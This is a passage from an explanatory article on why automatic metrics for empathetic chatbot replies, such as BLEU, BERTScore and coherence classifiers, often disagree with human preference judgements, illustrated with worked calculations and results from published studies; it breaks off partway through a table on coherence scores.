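# Why automatic metrics for empathetic dialogue disagree with human preference judgements

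## What the metrics and the human comparisons measure

Empathetic dialogue is conversation in which one party describes an experience and the other replies in a way meant to show understanding and care. Researchers train chatbots to give such replies and compare the chatbots in two ways. An automatic metric is a program that gives each reply a number. In a human comparison, people rate the replies or choose between them. Metrics are faster and cheaper than human judgement, but most researchers treat human judgement as the standard that a metric has to match, and metrics often fail to match it.

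In EmpatheticDialogues, the dataset behind much of this research, one person writes, "I finally got promoted today at work!" and another answers, "Congrats! That's great!" Suppose one chatbot replies "That's great!" and a second replies "You must have worked so hard for this. How will you celebrate?" A metric that counts words shared with the recorded answer scores the first reply high, since both of its words appear there, and the second zero. A person asked to pick the more empathetic reply may well pick the second, which acknowledges the speaker's effort and invites them to go on.

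### Empathy, affective and cognitive, expressed and perceived

Psychologists usually divide empathy into two kinds. Affective (or emotional) empathy is an observer's emotional reaction to another person's state. Cognitive empathy is the more deliberate process of inferring what the other person thinks and feels, for instance by taking their point of view. *CEM* (Sabour, Zheng and Huang, 2021), a paper on a chatbot with a store of commonsense knowledge, illustrates the difference with two replies to a proud speaker. "You must be proud" addresses the emotion, while "You must have worked really hard" addresses the situation behind it.

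Many papers don't specify which of these they mean. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) classified 48 papers and found that 28 described empathy vaguely or not at all. The most common form of evaluation, used in 19 papers, was a single label or rating that covered only the emotional side of empathy. "Empathy" scores from two papers may therefore measure different things, and so may a metric's score and a rater's score within one paper.

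A second distinction is between expressed empathy, which can be read in the words of a reply, and perceived empathy, which the recipient or a rater feels on reading it. Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, measured both in 1,833 customer-support conversations. Raters marked which of 16 intentions an utterance expressed, then scored from 1 to 5 how engaged, understanding, sympathetic and helpful it would seem to the customer. Utterances that expressed sympathy scored higher than others on perceived sympathy (3.48 against 3.04) but practically the same on perceived helpfulness (3.87 against 3.86). Perceived sympathy correlated only weakly with satisfaction (a rank correlation of 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1), while perceived helpfulness correlated more strongly (0.58). These numbers may not carry over to other settings, because people with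 a billing problem presumably want different things from people who are bereaved. But a program that detects sympathetic wording measures something narrower than how people perceive a reply.

### Where the reference replies come from

Rashkin, Smith and colleagues hired 810 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to build EmpatheticDialogues, the dataset described in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018). Each worker chose an emotion label and described, in one to three sentences, a situation in which they had felt that way. Workers then paired up for two short chats, and each talked about their own situation in one chat and listened in the other. The listener saw only the speaker's messages, not the label or the written description. This produced 24,850 conversations, with an average of 4.3 messages each and 15 words per message.

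The 32 labels range from "joyful" and "grateful" to "ashamed" and "devastated". The researchers steered workers towards labels that few had chosen, so most labels cover about 3% of the conversations. Some labels have nearly the same meaning, such as "afraid" and "terrified" or "angry" and "furious", so a metric that accepts only the exact label counts a near-synonym as an error.

When researchers test a chatbot on this dataset, they use the listener's recorded message as the reference reply. One paid worker typed that message, and nobody chose it as the best possible answer. It can say very little. In a conversation about a favourite meal, the listener writes only "nice" and "really?". It can also miss the point. In an example that Sabour and colleagues reproduce, the speaker has decided to get a puppy and has "put the word out", and the recorded listener asks, "Put what word? You mean published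 the info?" A chatbot that shares the speaker's excitement gets no credit for it when its reply is compared with that reference. Stock phrases, by contrast, can get too much credit. "Sorry to hear" is among the most frequent three-word sequences in the training conversations, so a chatbot that says it to everyone in distress will match many references.

In the 2018 study, raters gave the recorded human replies used as references 4.19 out of 5 for empathy, more than any chatbot received. Human replies no longer always rate higher. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), outside raters judged replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies by people with a background in psychology averaged 3.71, and replies by three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. When a chatbot writes a better reply than the reference, a metric that rewards similarity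 to the reference will sometimes penalise the improvement.

### The families of metric

Some metrics need the reference reply. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and word sequences that a reply shares with the reference. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore represent words as vectors, so a synonym can count as a near match. Perplexity measures how well a chatbot's underlying model predicts the reference reply, without using the reply the chatbot writes.

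Other metrics don't use a reference. Diversity metrics measure the proportion of distinct word sequences in a chatbot's output, which is low if the chatbot says the same thing to everyone. A coherence score is a model's estimate of how well a reply fits the preceding conversation. Emotion accuracy is the share of cases in which a classifier's emotion label matches the label in the dataset. Empathy classifiers look for particular kinds of empathy in a reply's wording. The most common ones use EPITOME, a scheme for expressed empathy from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). The newest metrics use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score replies or choose between them.

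*Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies of emotional-support chatbots and found no standard selection from this list. Most papers report several metrics, so at least one is likely to favour the paper's own system.

### How people give their verdicts

The simplest way to collect human judgements is to ask for ratings. Rashkin and colleagues showed workers one reply at a time and had them score it from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much") for empathy, relevance and fluency, with at least 100 ratings per chatbot. For empathy, workers judged whether the reply showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. Ratings make it easy to compare many chatbots, but two people with the same opinion of a reply can give it different scores.

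Sabour and colleagues rejected ratings for that reason. They also rejected the usual alternative, simply asking which of two replies is better, because each rater then applies their own criteria. Their pairwise preference (A/B) test instead asked separately which reply was more coherent, which showed more understanding and a more fitting emotion, and which conveyed more about the context. Three crowdworkers judged each of 100 pairs. They could declare a tie, though the instructions discouraged it.

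A model's win rate depends on whether ties are counted. Against an earlier chatbot called EmpDG, CEM won 54.3% of the empathy comparisons and lost 33.3%, which leaves about 12% tied. Its win rate is 54% with ties included in the total and 62% without them. Papers do not always specify which figure they report.

In the same experiment, a diversity metric and the raters disagreed slightly. CEM scored 2.99 on the metric and another rival, MIME, scored 1.90. But when people chose the more informative reply, CEM won 48.6% of comparisons and lost 45.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sabour and colleagues suspect that some raters may have mistaken longer replies for more informative ones, since MIME's replies averaged 12.8 words and CEM's averaged 9.6.

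Protocols also differ in how much of the conversation the rater sees. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) points out that choosing between two single replies is quick and avoids differences in how raters use a rating scale, but cannot show whether a chatbot repeats itself across turns. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five protocols and found none that was best overall. Choosing between replies at each turn worked well when one chatbot's replies clearly fitted the context better, while comparing whole conversations worked better for differences that emerge only over several turns.

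The human judge is usually a crowdworker who reads a stranger's conversation. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions from four rating frameworks. The one for EmpatheticDialogues is about the text, namely whether the responses demonstrated an understanding of the person's feelings. The Perceived Empathy framework has raters guess how far reading the response would make the other person feel understood, validated or cared for. Lahnala and colleagues hold that first-person reports are more accurate than such guesses. Xu and Jiang concede that their own raters may have misjudged what customers perceived, although they add that customers' feedback has biases too. A metric can therefore disagree with human judgement partly because the judgement is noisy, or is about something other than what the metric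 measures.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest statistic is the raw agreement rate, which is the share of pairs in which the metric and people rank the same item higher. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is the number of pairs that both order the same way minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 (exactly reversed rankings) through 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

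Four of the chatbots that Rashkin and colleagues tested serve as an example here. Two retrieve a reply from a set of human-written ones, and two generate their own. One of each kind was trained only on Reddit conversations, and the other was trained on Reddit conversations and then on EmpatheticDialogues.

| Chatbot | BLEU | Human empathy rating |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, further training | 5.88 | 3.76 |
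| Generation, further training | 6.27 | 3.25 |
| Retrieval, Reddit only | 4.10 | 2.82 |
| Generation, Reddit only | 5.01 | 2.31 |

The four chatbots form six pairs. BLEU scores and human ratings give the same order for four pairs and opposite orders for two, so raw agreement is 67% and tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. In the four pairs where the orders match, only one chatbot had the further training, and it ranks higher on both measures. The other two pairs compare retrieval with generation under the same training, and in both, the chatbot that people found less empathetic has the higher BLEU score.

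*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that, without ties, tau is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 75% agreement corresponds to a tau of 0.50. Published figures don't always fit this rule. *ER-EDF* (2026), a paper on spoken empathetic dialogue, reports 75% agreement for one metric and a tau-b (the variant that adjusts for ties) of 0.22. This tau-b measures how the size of the metric's margin relates to the human choice, while the agreement rate measures how often the metric picks the same winner as humans do.

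Ties also make metrics harder to compare. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example with six translations, four of which human raters score equally. One metric reproduces all the ties and gets one pair out of 15 wrong. Another predicts no ties and gets six pairs wrong, yet their tau-b values are 0.78 and 0.77. The paper recommends an agreement rate that counts correctly predicted ties, which is 93% for the first metric and 60% for the second.

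A high agreement rate can also come from the base rate alone. If people prefer chatbot A in 80 out of 100 pairs, a metric that always favours A agrees with them 80% of the time, regardless of the individual replies. Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), is meant to correct for this. Here p_o is the raw agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected by chance if people and the metric each kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. In the example, p_o and p_e are both 0.8, so kappa is zero.

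Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score considerably. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and found that 85% raw agreement went with a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement on an evenly split choice between two options would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw rate also leaves out the comparisons that people had called ties, where the judges presumably did worst.

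A low kappa does not always mean that two raters disagree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, two annotators gave almost everything a 4 or a 5. On one question they chose the same score 78.6% of the time, yet kappa was −0.11. When nearly all scores are the same, the agreement expected by chance is so high that a few mismatches determine kappa. It is hard to interpret an agreement figure without knowing how the ratings were distributed.

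All of these statistics can apply either to whole chatbots or to single replies. The table above ranks whole chatbots, each by its average over many replies. A metric with only a slight tendency to score the better reply higher can still put two chatbots in the right order when its scores are averaged over a few hundred examples, even if it is of little use for deciding which of two particular replies is better. Machine-translation researchers often report both levels. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), for instance, gives the share of system pairs ranked in the right order and, separately, a Kendall's tau for individual translations.

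### The warning of 2016

Doubts about overlap metrics predate the work on empathy. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, took 20 conversational contexts from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, with five candidate replies to each. Twenty-five volunteers scored every reply from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, and the researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest. On the Twitter replies, the best metric, a version of BLEU that counts single words and two-word sequences, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human scores. ROUGE had 0.12, and the embedding metrics of the time had about 0.2. On the Ubuntu replies, no metric correlated significantly with the human scores. Scores from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95, so unreliable human scoring does not explain the metrics'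 low correlations.

Even the 0.36 overstates how well BLEU matches human judgement. It fell to 0.20 after the researchers removed punctuation and very common words, which contribute little to the meaning. They explain the weak match by the many good responses a conversation allows. If someone suggests going to see a movie, one reasonable reply is that you hate that stuff and would prefer something active, and another is "Oh sure!" followed by the name of a film. If the first is the reference, the second gets a BLEU score of 0.

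The study was small, with 100 replies per dataset and one reference for each context. It included no specifically empathetic conversation and predated BERTScore, so it could not settle how today's metrics behave on empathetic replies. But it meant that anyone who used a metric without checking it against human judgements had to justify doing so. Rashkin and colleagues cited it when they introduced EmpatheticDialogues. They warned that automatic metrics do not always correlate with human judgements, and printed BLEU beside the human ratings so that readers could see how well the two aligned. Three years later, Sabour and colleagues cited it as their reason for leaving BLEU out. *ES4R* (2026), a paper on empathetic replies to speech, still lists BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore among its primary automatic metrics, alongside A/B tests by three researchers and scores from GPT-5.

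## Closeness to a reference reply: ChatGPT in 2023 and EmoStance in 2026

BLEU and BERTScore, the two most common measures of closeness to a reference reply, come from tasks like translation, where a good output has to mean the same as the reference. An empathetic reply can be good without meaning the same as the reference, so a low score can mean either that the reply is bad or that it is good in a different way.

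### The BLEU calculation

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed the metric for machine translation. It starts from precision, the share of words in the generated text that also occur in the reference. It then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Each word in the reference can count as a match only once, so a chatbot that writes "sorry sorry sorry" gets credit for one "sorry". *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the whole formula:

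BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the precisions for sequences of one to four words, and BP is a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 (no effect) if the generated text is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the generated text. Without it, a system could score well by writing only a few safe words. BLEU-4 uses all four precisions, while BLEU-2 uses only p₁ and p₂. Most papers multiply the result by 100.

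*Is ChatGPT Equipped with Emotional Dialogue Capabilities?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a speaker's dog has just died after a car hit it. The recorded listener writes "Oh I am so sorry. That must be fresh on your heart" and adds "may he rest in peace". Four older chatbots all replied: "Oh no! I am so sorry to hear that." ChatGPT wrote "I'm so sorry for your loss", added that losing a beloved pet "can be incredibly hard", and asked whether the speaker would like to talk about it more. The scores below count "I'm" as "I am" and ignore punctuation and capitals.

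| | Older chatbots | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 6 of 9 | 6 of 23 |
| Two-word sequences matched | 3 of 8 | 3 of 22 |
| Three-word sequences matched | 2 of 7 | 2 of 21 |
| Four-word sequences matched | 1 of 6 | 1 of 20 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.41 | 1 |
| BLEU-4 (× 100) | 13.6 | 11.4 |

The two replies have the same number of matches with the reference, and every match longer than one word comes from "I am so sorry". ChatGPT's mention of the pet and its offer to talk lower its score because they add words that the reference doesn't contain. Without the brevity penalty, the stock phrase would score 33.0 and ChatGPT's reply 11.4. The penalty removes most of that gap, but the stock phrase still scores higher. If "I'm" counted as a single word, ChatGPT's reply would share no three-word sequence with the reference and its BLEU-4 would be zero. Researchers usually avoid such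 extremes by pooling the counts over a whole test set before dividing, but the pooled counts still consist of matches like these.

### The BERTScore calculation

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) aims to fix BLEU's failure to match paraphrases. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

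BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model such as BERT turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "fresh" in "fresh on your heart" has a different vector from "fresh" in "fresh bread". The program then computes the cosine similarity between every token in the reference and every token in the generated reply. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For each token, it keeps only the similarity to the closest token in the other text, and averages these values. With k reference tokens r₁ … r_k and m reply tokens c₁ … c_m, the three scores are:

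Precision: P = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

Recall: R = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision is high when everything in the reply has a close counterpart in the reference. Recall is high when the reply covers everything in the reference. F1, which most papers report, combines the two. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more.

Raw scores fall in a narrow range, and even unrelated sentences score fairly high. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because of how language models arrange their vectors. They suggest rescaling each score to (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. This makes the scores easier to read without changing any ranking. If b were 0.83, for instance, raw scores of 0.8733 and 0.8671 would become 0.25 and 0.22, so a difference in the third decimal place can be worth attention. The scores also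 depend on which language model supplies the vectors, so BERTScores of 0.65 in one paper and 0.87 in another don't show which chatbot is better.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, and on most tests it matched human judgements better than BLEU did. They did not test it on dialogue, where recognising synonyms helps much less because two good replies can mean different things. Someone whose dog has died might be offered a chance to talk or told "may he rest in peace", and neither reply is a paraphrase of the other.

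### Four prompts for ChatGPT

In *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation*, Qian, Zhang and Liu (2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, on EmpatheticDialogues. The model is long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because one model wrote all the replies and only the prompt changed.

The plain prompt contained a task description and the conversation so far. The researchers tried three changes to it. A "similar examples" prompt added a few conversations from the training data that resembled the current one. A "knowledge" prompt added inferences from a commonsense model, such as what the speaker probably wanted or felt. With a "two-stage" prompt, the researchers first asked ChatGPT to work out the speaker's emotion and situation, and then asked for a reply.

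For the human comparison, the researchers randomly selected 100 test conversations. Three annotators saw each context with two replies and chose the more empathetic one, or called it a tie if they saw no real difference. The percentages below include ties in the total.

| Prompt | BERTScore F1 | BLEU-4 | Wins on empathy against plain | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8733 | 1.86 | – | – |
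| Similar examples | 0.8756 | 2.23 | 26.3% | 25.3% |
| Knowledge | 0.8703 | 1.47 | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Two-stage | 0.8671 | 1.37 | 59.3% | 17.3% |

The two-stage prompt scored lowest on both metrics but did by far the best in human judgements. Using similar examples raised both metrics, but annotators showed almost no preference. Of 300 judgements, 79 (26.3%) went one way, 76 (25.3%) went the other, and the rest were ties. Annotators gave the same ranking when they judged coherence and informativeness instead of empathy.

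Kendall's tau measures how well each metric's ranking of the prompts agrees with the human ranking. The human ranking, based on how far each prompt beat the plain one, is two-stage, knowledge, similar examples, plain. Four prompts form six pairs, and BERTScore orders only one of them as people did (similar examples above plain), so its tau is (1 − 5) / 6, or −0.67. BLEU-4 ranks the prompts in the same order as BERTScore and has the same tau. In the one pair where the metrics and people agree, people favoured similar examples by a margin of only three judgements.

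Tau is unreliable with only four prompts, since a random ordering would score this low or lower one time in six. The annotators also never compared the three changed prompts with each other, so the ranking of those three is indirect. The direct comparison between the two-stage and plain prompts, at 178 judgements to 52, is much stronger evidence.

It is also unclear which version of ChatGPT the annotators saw as the baseline. The 0.8733 in the table belongs to ChatGPT without examples, but the paper says its human evaluation used ChatGPT with five randomly chosen example conversations, which scored 0.8774 on BERTScore and 2.65 on BLEU-4. If that version was the baseline, the disagreement is even worse, because all three changes lowered both metrics while people liked all three at least marginally better, and tau is −1.

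### Why the better replies scored lower

Qian and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that most automatic metrics give higher scores to replies close to the reference. A chatbot that adds thoughts or information may produce a reply that differs from the reference, even when people like it.

BERTScore's precision and recall fit this explanation. The two-stage prompt lowered precision from 0.8679 to 0.8575, but recall only from 0.8791 to 0.8772. So the replies still covered the reference almost as well, and most of the loss came from material with no close counterpart in the reference. One printed example shows such material. A speaker is sad because the girl of his dreams seems to like someone else, and he plans to talk to her when she returns from abroad. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT calls this a good plan and recommends honesty. With the two-stage prompt, it acknowledges that he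 feels sad, notes that the distance makes things harder, and asks how he might approach the conversation.

Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT guessed the emotion or situation wrong and so wrote a less relevant reply. When Qian and colleagues replaced its guess with the dataset's own emotion label, BERTScore rose from 0.8671 to 0.8702. With the dataset's description of the situation, it rose to 0.8690. Even with this correct information, the replies were further from the reference than those from the plain prompt, which scored 0.8733, so wrong guesses probably explain only part of the drop, perhaps up to half.

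Example conversations, by contrast, raise ChatGPT's scores, presumably because they show it how the dataset's crowdworkers write. The examples don't have to resemble the conversation at hand, since five random ones raised BLEU-4 from 1.86 to 2.65. A chatbot can score higher on these metrics by imitating the crowdworkers, but the annotators apparently saw little value in that.

The human preference may have a weakness too, because annotators may like longer replies for their own sake. The paper prints three examples for each prompt, and the two-stage reply is longer every time: 48 words against 24, 38 against 30, and 32 against 18. Qian and colleagues did not control for length, so part of the 59.3% may come from length rather than empathy.

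Other researchers have since tried to avoid relying on one reference reply by scoring how well a reply fits the conversation or by restricting BERTScore to emotion words.

### How one system can make a correlation

The same paper contains data that seem to favour BERTScore. The annotators rated six systems for empathy from 1 to 5, again on 100 conversations. ChatGPT had five random examples in its prompt here. BlenderBot is a general chatbot further trained on EmpatheticDialogues, and the other four are small models built specifically for empathetic replies.

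| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Human empathy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.8736 | 0.8816 | 0.8774 | 4.64 |
| BlenderBot | 0.8285 | 0.8675 | 0.8474 | 3.89 |
| CEM | 0.8577 | 0.8604 | 0.8589 | 3.08 |
| CASE | 0.8571 | 0.8613 | 0.8591 | 3.04 |
| EmpHi | 0.8359 | 0.8568 | 0.8459 | 3.00 |
| KEMP | 0.8533 | 0.8597 | 0.8564 | 2.83 |

BERTScore F1 and the human ratings rank ten of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order and five in the opposite order, so tau is 0.33. This modest positive relationship comes entirely from ChatGPT, which is first on both measures, so all five of its pairs agree. Among the other five systems, five pairs agree and five disagree, so tau is 0.

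The effect is larger with Pearson's correlation, which depends on the size of the differences between models and not only on their order. The correlation is 0.60 with ChatGPT included and −0.50 without it. BlenderBot causes most of the reversal, because people rated it well above the four specialised models even though its F1 was lower than three of theirs.

BERTScore scored ChatGPT above the older systems but failed to rank the rest, so a paper that reports only the 0.60 could make it look like a better stand-in for human ratings than it is. ChatGPT's lead was large, and people preferred it to each of the four specialised models in at least 89% of comparisons. The failure to rank the other systems may partly lie in the human ratings, because the four specialised models are within 0.25 points of each other and another set of annotators might have ordered them differently. Close ratings don't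 explain the failure with BlenderBot, which people rated at least 0.8 points above each of those four.

Correlations over a few systems are fragile in translation too. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore F1 correlated with human scores at 0.988 or higher for translation into English from six of the seven languages they tested. For Turkish, which had only five systems, the correlation was 0.499, and giving rare words more weight raised it to 0.826.

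BERTScore recall does better than F1 on the six systems. It places BlenderBot second, as people did, and tau is 0.73 including ChatGPT and 0.60 excluding it. This makes sense if people don't mind extra material, which lowers precision but not recall. However, a good correlation is easier to find when recall is picked as the best of three scores after seeing the results. On the four prompts, recall gives the same mostly reversed order as F1.

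### Two further reports from 2023 and 2024

Zhao and colleagues compared ChatGPT, given two example conversations in its prompt, with seven specialised systems on EmpatheticDialogues. ChatGPT had the lowest BLEU-2 of the eight (4.07, against 8.06 for the specialised system EmpSOA) and the lowest ROUGE-L (12.70 against 21.64). Three professional annotators then compared 100 pairs of replies from ChatGPT and EmpSOA. ChatGPT won 54.33% of the empathy comparisons, lost 8.00% and tied the rest.

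Their explanation is similar to Qian and colleagues' but gives more detail about the content of the replies. ChatGPT's replies averaged 21.77 tokens, compared with 14.89 for the other systems. When the speaker was in a bad state, ChatGPT tended to suggest solutions more often than the recorded listeners did. The paper also criticises ChatGPT for restating the user's emotion so regularly that users may get bored.

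A second experiment in the same paper shows that distance from the reference is not a sign of empathy either. It used ESConv, a dataset of longer conversations in which trained crowdworkers support someone with a problem. ChatGPT again scored below a specialised system, MISC, with a BLEU-4 of 1.02 against 1.83. One professional annotator played the person seeking help in 89 conversations with each system. ChatGPT won the overall comparison 65 to 12 but lost on empathy, 16 to 40. Zhao and colleagues attribute the empathy result to ChatGPT giving advice before it had comforted the person. Lower overlap therefore accompanied more empathy in one experiment and less in the other. BLEU measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with the reference, but does not distinguish an attentive question from premature advice.

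*EmPO* (Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) dropped word-overlap and vector-similarity metrics from its evaluation because they had not correlated with the perceived quality of replies in preliminary experiments. The mismatch was most obvious for the largest models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, which wrote good replies but got low overlap scores. *EmPO* kept BERTScore only as a sanity check.

Their own results suggest that even this role is limited. Further training Zephyr-7B, a small general-purpose chat model, on EmpatheticDialogues raised its BERTScore F1 from 0.860 to 0.870. Raters with an education in psychology or social work then scored replies in 135 conversations from 0 to 100 on four aspects of empathy, with three raters per conversation. They gave the highest scores to the original model, which had the lowest BERTScore, and rated the dataset's human replies below the models' replies.

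Length complicates this case as well, and here the researchers examined it. The original model's replies averaged 152 characters, against 65 for the recorded ones. When they made the model write shorter replies, averaging 75 characters, its BERTScore rose from 0.860 to 0.865, but its human ratings fell by 0.30 to 0.45 standard deviations, depending on the aspect. Sotolar and colleagues attribute part of the raters' preference to a known bias towards longer text, which would mean the raters were partly wrong. But a 75-character reply also has less room for a question or a specific detail, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Most of the rating differences in the study also lose significance after correction for multiple tests.

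### EmoStance in 2026

In September 2026, BERTScore was still a standard metric in papers on empathetic dialogue. *EmoStance* (Jin, Ge and Tian, 2026) reports it alongside an unusually detailed human comparison, and this time the metric and the overall human verdict agree.

EmoStance is a method for deciding how a reply should relate to the speaker's feelings before writing it. Four language models labelled each message in EmpatheticDialogues with an emoji. The researchers used these labels to train a component that predicts the emotional orientation of the next reply, such as reassurance or shared excitement. The component passes this orientation, as a set of numbers, to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whose weights stay unchanged. EmoStance uses the emoji only for training, and they don't appear in the replies.

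All seven comparison systems use the same Mistral model. LLM-only uses it as is, LLM-prompt adds emotional instructions to the prompt, and LLM-SFT trains the model further on example replies. EmPO-DPO follows the method of Sotolar and colleagues. The researchers rebuilt CASE, APTNESS and Sibyl from published systems, so the results don't apply to the originals.

Twenty annotators made 800 judgements, 40 each. Each time, they saw a conversation, two anonymous replies and a single question. They could choose a reply, call both equally good or call both bad. EmoStance won 395 times and lost 240 times, and the other 165 judgements were neutral. Its decisive win rate, which excludes neutral judgements, was 62.2%, and it won 49.4% of all judgements.

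The last column of the table gives EmoStance's decisive win rate against each system, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L are multiplied by 100. METEOR is an overlap metric that also counts shared word stems and synonyms as matches.

| System | BERTScore F1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | EmoStance's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoStance | 0.6523 | 3.99 | 14.53 | 0.1594 | – |
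| Sibyl | 0.6492 | 2.43 | 11.15 | 0.2027 | 42.6% (31.0–55.1) |
| EmPO-DPO | 0.6479 | 3.45 | 13.05 | 0.1694 | 58.1% (47.9–67.6) |
| LLM-SFT | 0.6440 | 3.29 | 13.10 | 0.1624 | 62.6% (52.8–71.5) |
| LLM-prompt | 0.6353 | 1.52 | 8.67 | 0.2199 | 56.5% (46.3–66.2) |
| LLM-only | 0.6348 | 1.68 | 9.08 | 0.2042 | 54.4% (44.2–64.3) |
| CASE | 0.6240 | 3.09 | 13.54 | 0.1379 | 78.4% (69.5–85.3) |
| APTNESS | 0.6187 | 1.07 | 7.68 | 0.1906 | 73.5% (64.0–81.2) |

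EmoStance has the highest BERTScore, BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L. People clearly preferred it to CASE and APTNESS, but the other five comparisons are inconclusive. The result against LLM-SFT is significant on its own, but not after correcting for the seven comparisons. EmoStance lost more often than it won against Sibyl, which draws on commonsense inferences about how the conversation might continue. That comparison has only 61 decisive judgements, and the interval for EmoStance's win rate includes 50%.

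BERTScore thus agrees with people wherever the human result is clear, since CASE and APTNESS also have the two lowest BERTScores, but its agreement on the other six systems is doubtful. Ranking all eight systems by how well they did against EmoStance, with EmoStance itself at 50%, gives a tau of 0.50 with BERTScore, which falls to 0.20 without CASE and APTNESS. As with ChatGPT in 2023, most of the agreement comes from a few systems that differ sharply from the rest. The human ranking of the remaining six is uncertain, so even a perfect metric might not have scored much higher.

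The other reference-based metrics do worse over all eight systems, with a tau of 0.29 for METEOR, 0.21 for BLEU-2 and 0 for ROUGE-L. METEOR ranks EmoStance seventh of eight. ROUGE-L ranks CASE second, although CASE lost to EmoStance more heavily than any other system did. CASE's replies are extremely repetitive, with only 2.8% of their two-word sequences distinct, against 24.5% for EmoStance. Stock phrases that crowdworkers also used evidently raise word-overlap scores considerably.

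### What the annotators preferred about EmoStance

The 62.2% is an average over five questions, with 160 judgements for each. EmoStance's advantage is concentrated in two of them. It won 75.9% of decisive judgements on context specificity, which is whether a reply uses the concrete details of the conversation. It won 73.5% on "felt responded", where annotators chose the reply that would make the speaker feel more seriously responded to or understood.

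The results on the other questions are inconclusive. EmoStance won 56.0% on matching the speaker's emotional state and 57.7% on naturalness. When judges were asked which reply sounded more template-like, excessive or preachy, EmoStance came out better in only 45.1% of decisive judgements. If the researchers had asked only about emotional fit, they would have found no clear difference between EmoStance and its rivals, even with the same replies and BERTScores. Whether a metric agrees with people therefore depends partly on what the researchers ask.

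Jin and colleagues also report a "Generic" score, which is supposed to be low for good systems, but it gives almost the opposite result to the annotators' judgements of specificity. By this measure, 41.9% of EmoStance's replies were generic, against 2.3% for LLM-only and 0.2% for APTNESS. Only CASE had a higher share, at 47.3%.

The score misleads because it flags any reply that matches one of a fixed set of generic patterns or has at most four tokens, without comparing the reply with the conversation. A short reply that responds to exactly what the speaker said can count as generic, while a long paragraph of advice that would suit anyone can pass. Jin and colleagues still give the score some credence. They accept that EmoStance sometimes falls back on safe, formulaic phrases, which fits its weak result on the template question.

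Another experiment compares the full EmoStance system with a version that has the predicted orientation switched off. That version had a Generic score of 3.3% on a sample of test conversations, while the full system scored 16.4% on the same kind of sample. In a separate set of 300 human judgements, annotators preferred the full system in 85.7% of the decisive ones.

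## Coherence scores: the 2022 stress test of trained dialogue metrics

Coherence scores avoid the problems of a single reference reply because they measure only how well a reply fits the conversation before it. Many come from classifiers trained on existing conversations, and these classifiers can learn only the distinctions that their training examples contain.

### How researchers build a coherence score

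Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, describe a typical method. They start with RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, and train it on contexts paired with replies. In some pairs the reply is the one that actually came next, and in the others it is a random reply from the dataset. The model learns to tell the two apart, and it scores a new reply by estimating the probability that it is the true one. Training requires no human ratings, because the dataset already shows which reply came next.

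If true and random replies are equally common in training, a perfect classifier would give this score:

score = a / (a + b)

Here a is how often the reply follows this context, and b is how often the reply occurs in the whole dataset. Suppose someone writes, "My grandmother died on Sunday. I was going to visit her that afternoon." The frequencies below are invented.

| Reply | a (per million) | b (per million) | Score |
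|---|---|---|---|
| "I always have mushrooms on my pizza." | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| "I'm so sorry to hear that." | 60,000 | 30,000 | 0.67 |
| "Funerals are expensive. Have you compared prices?" | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
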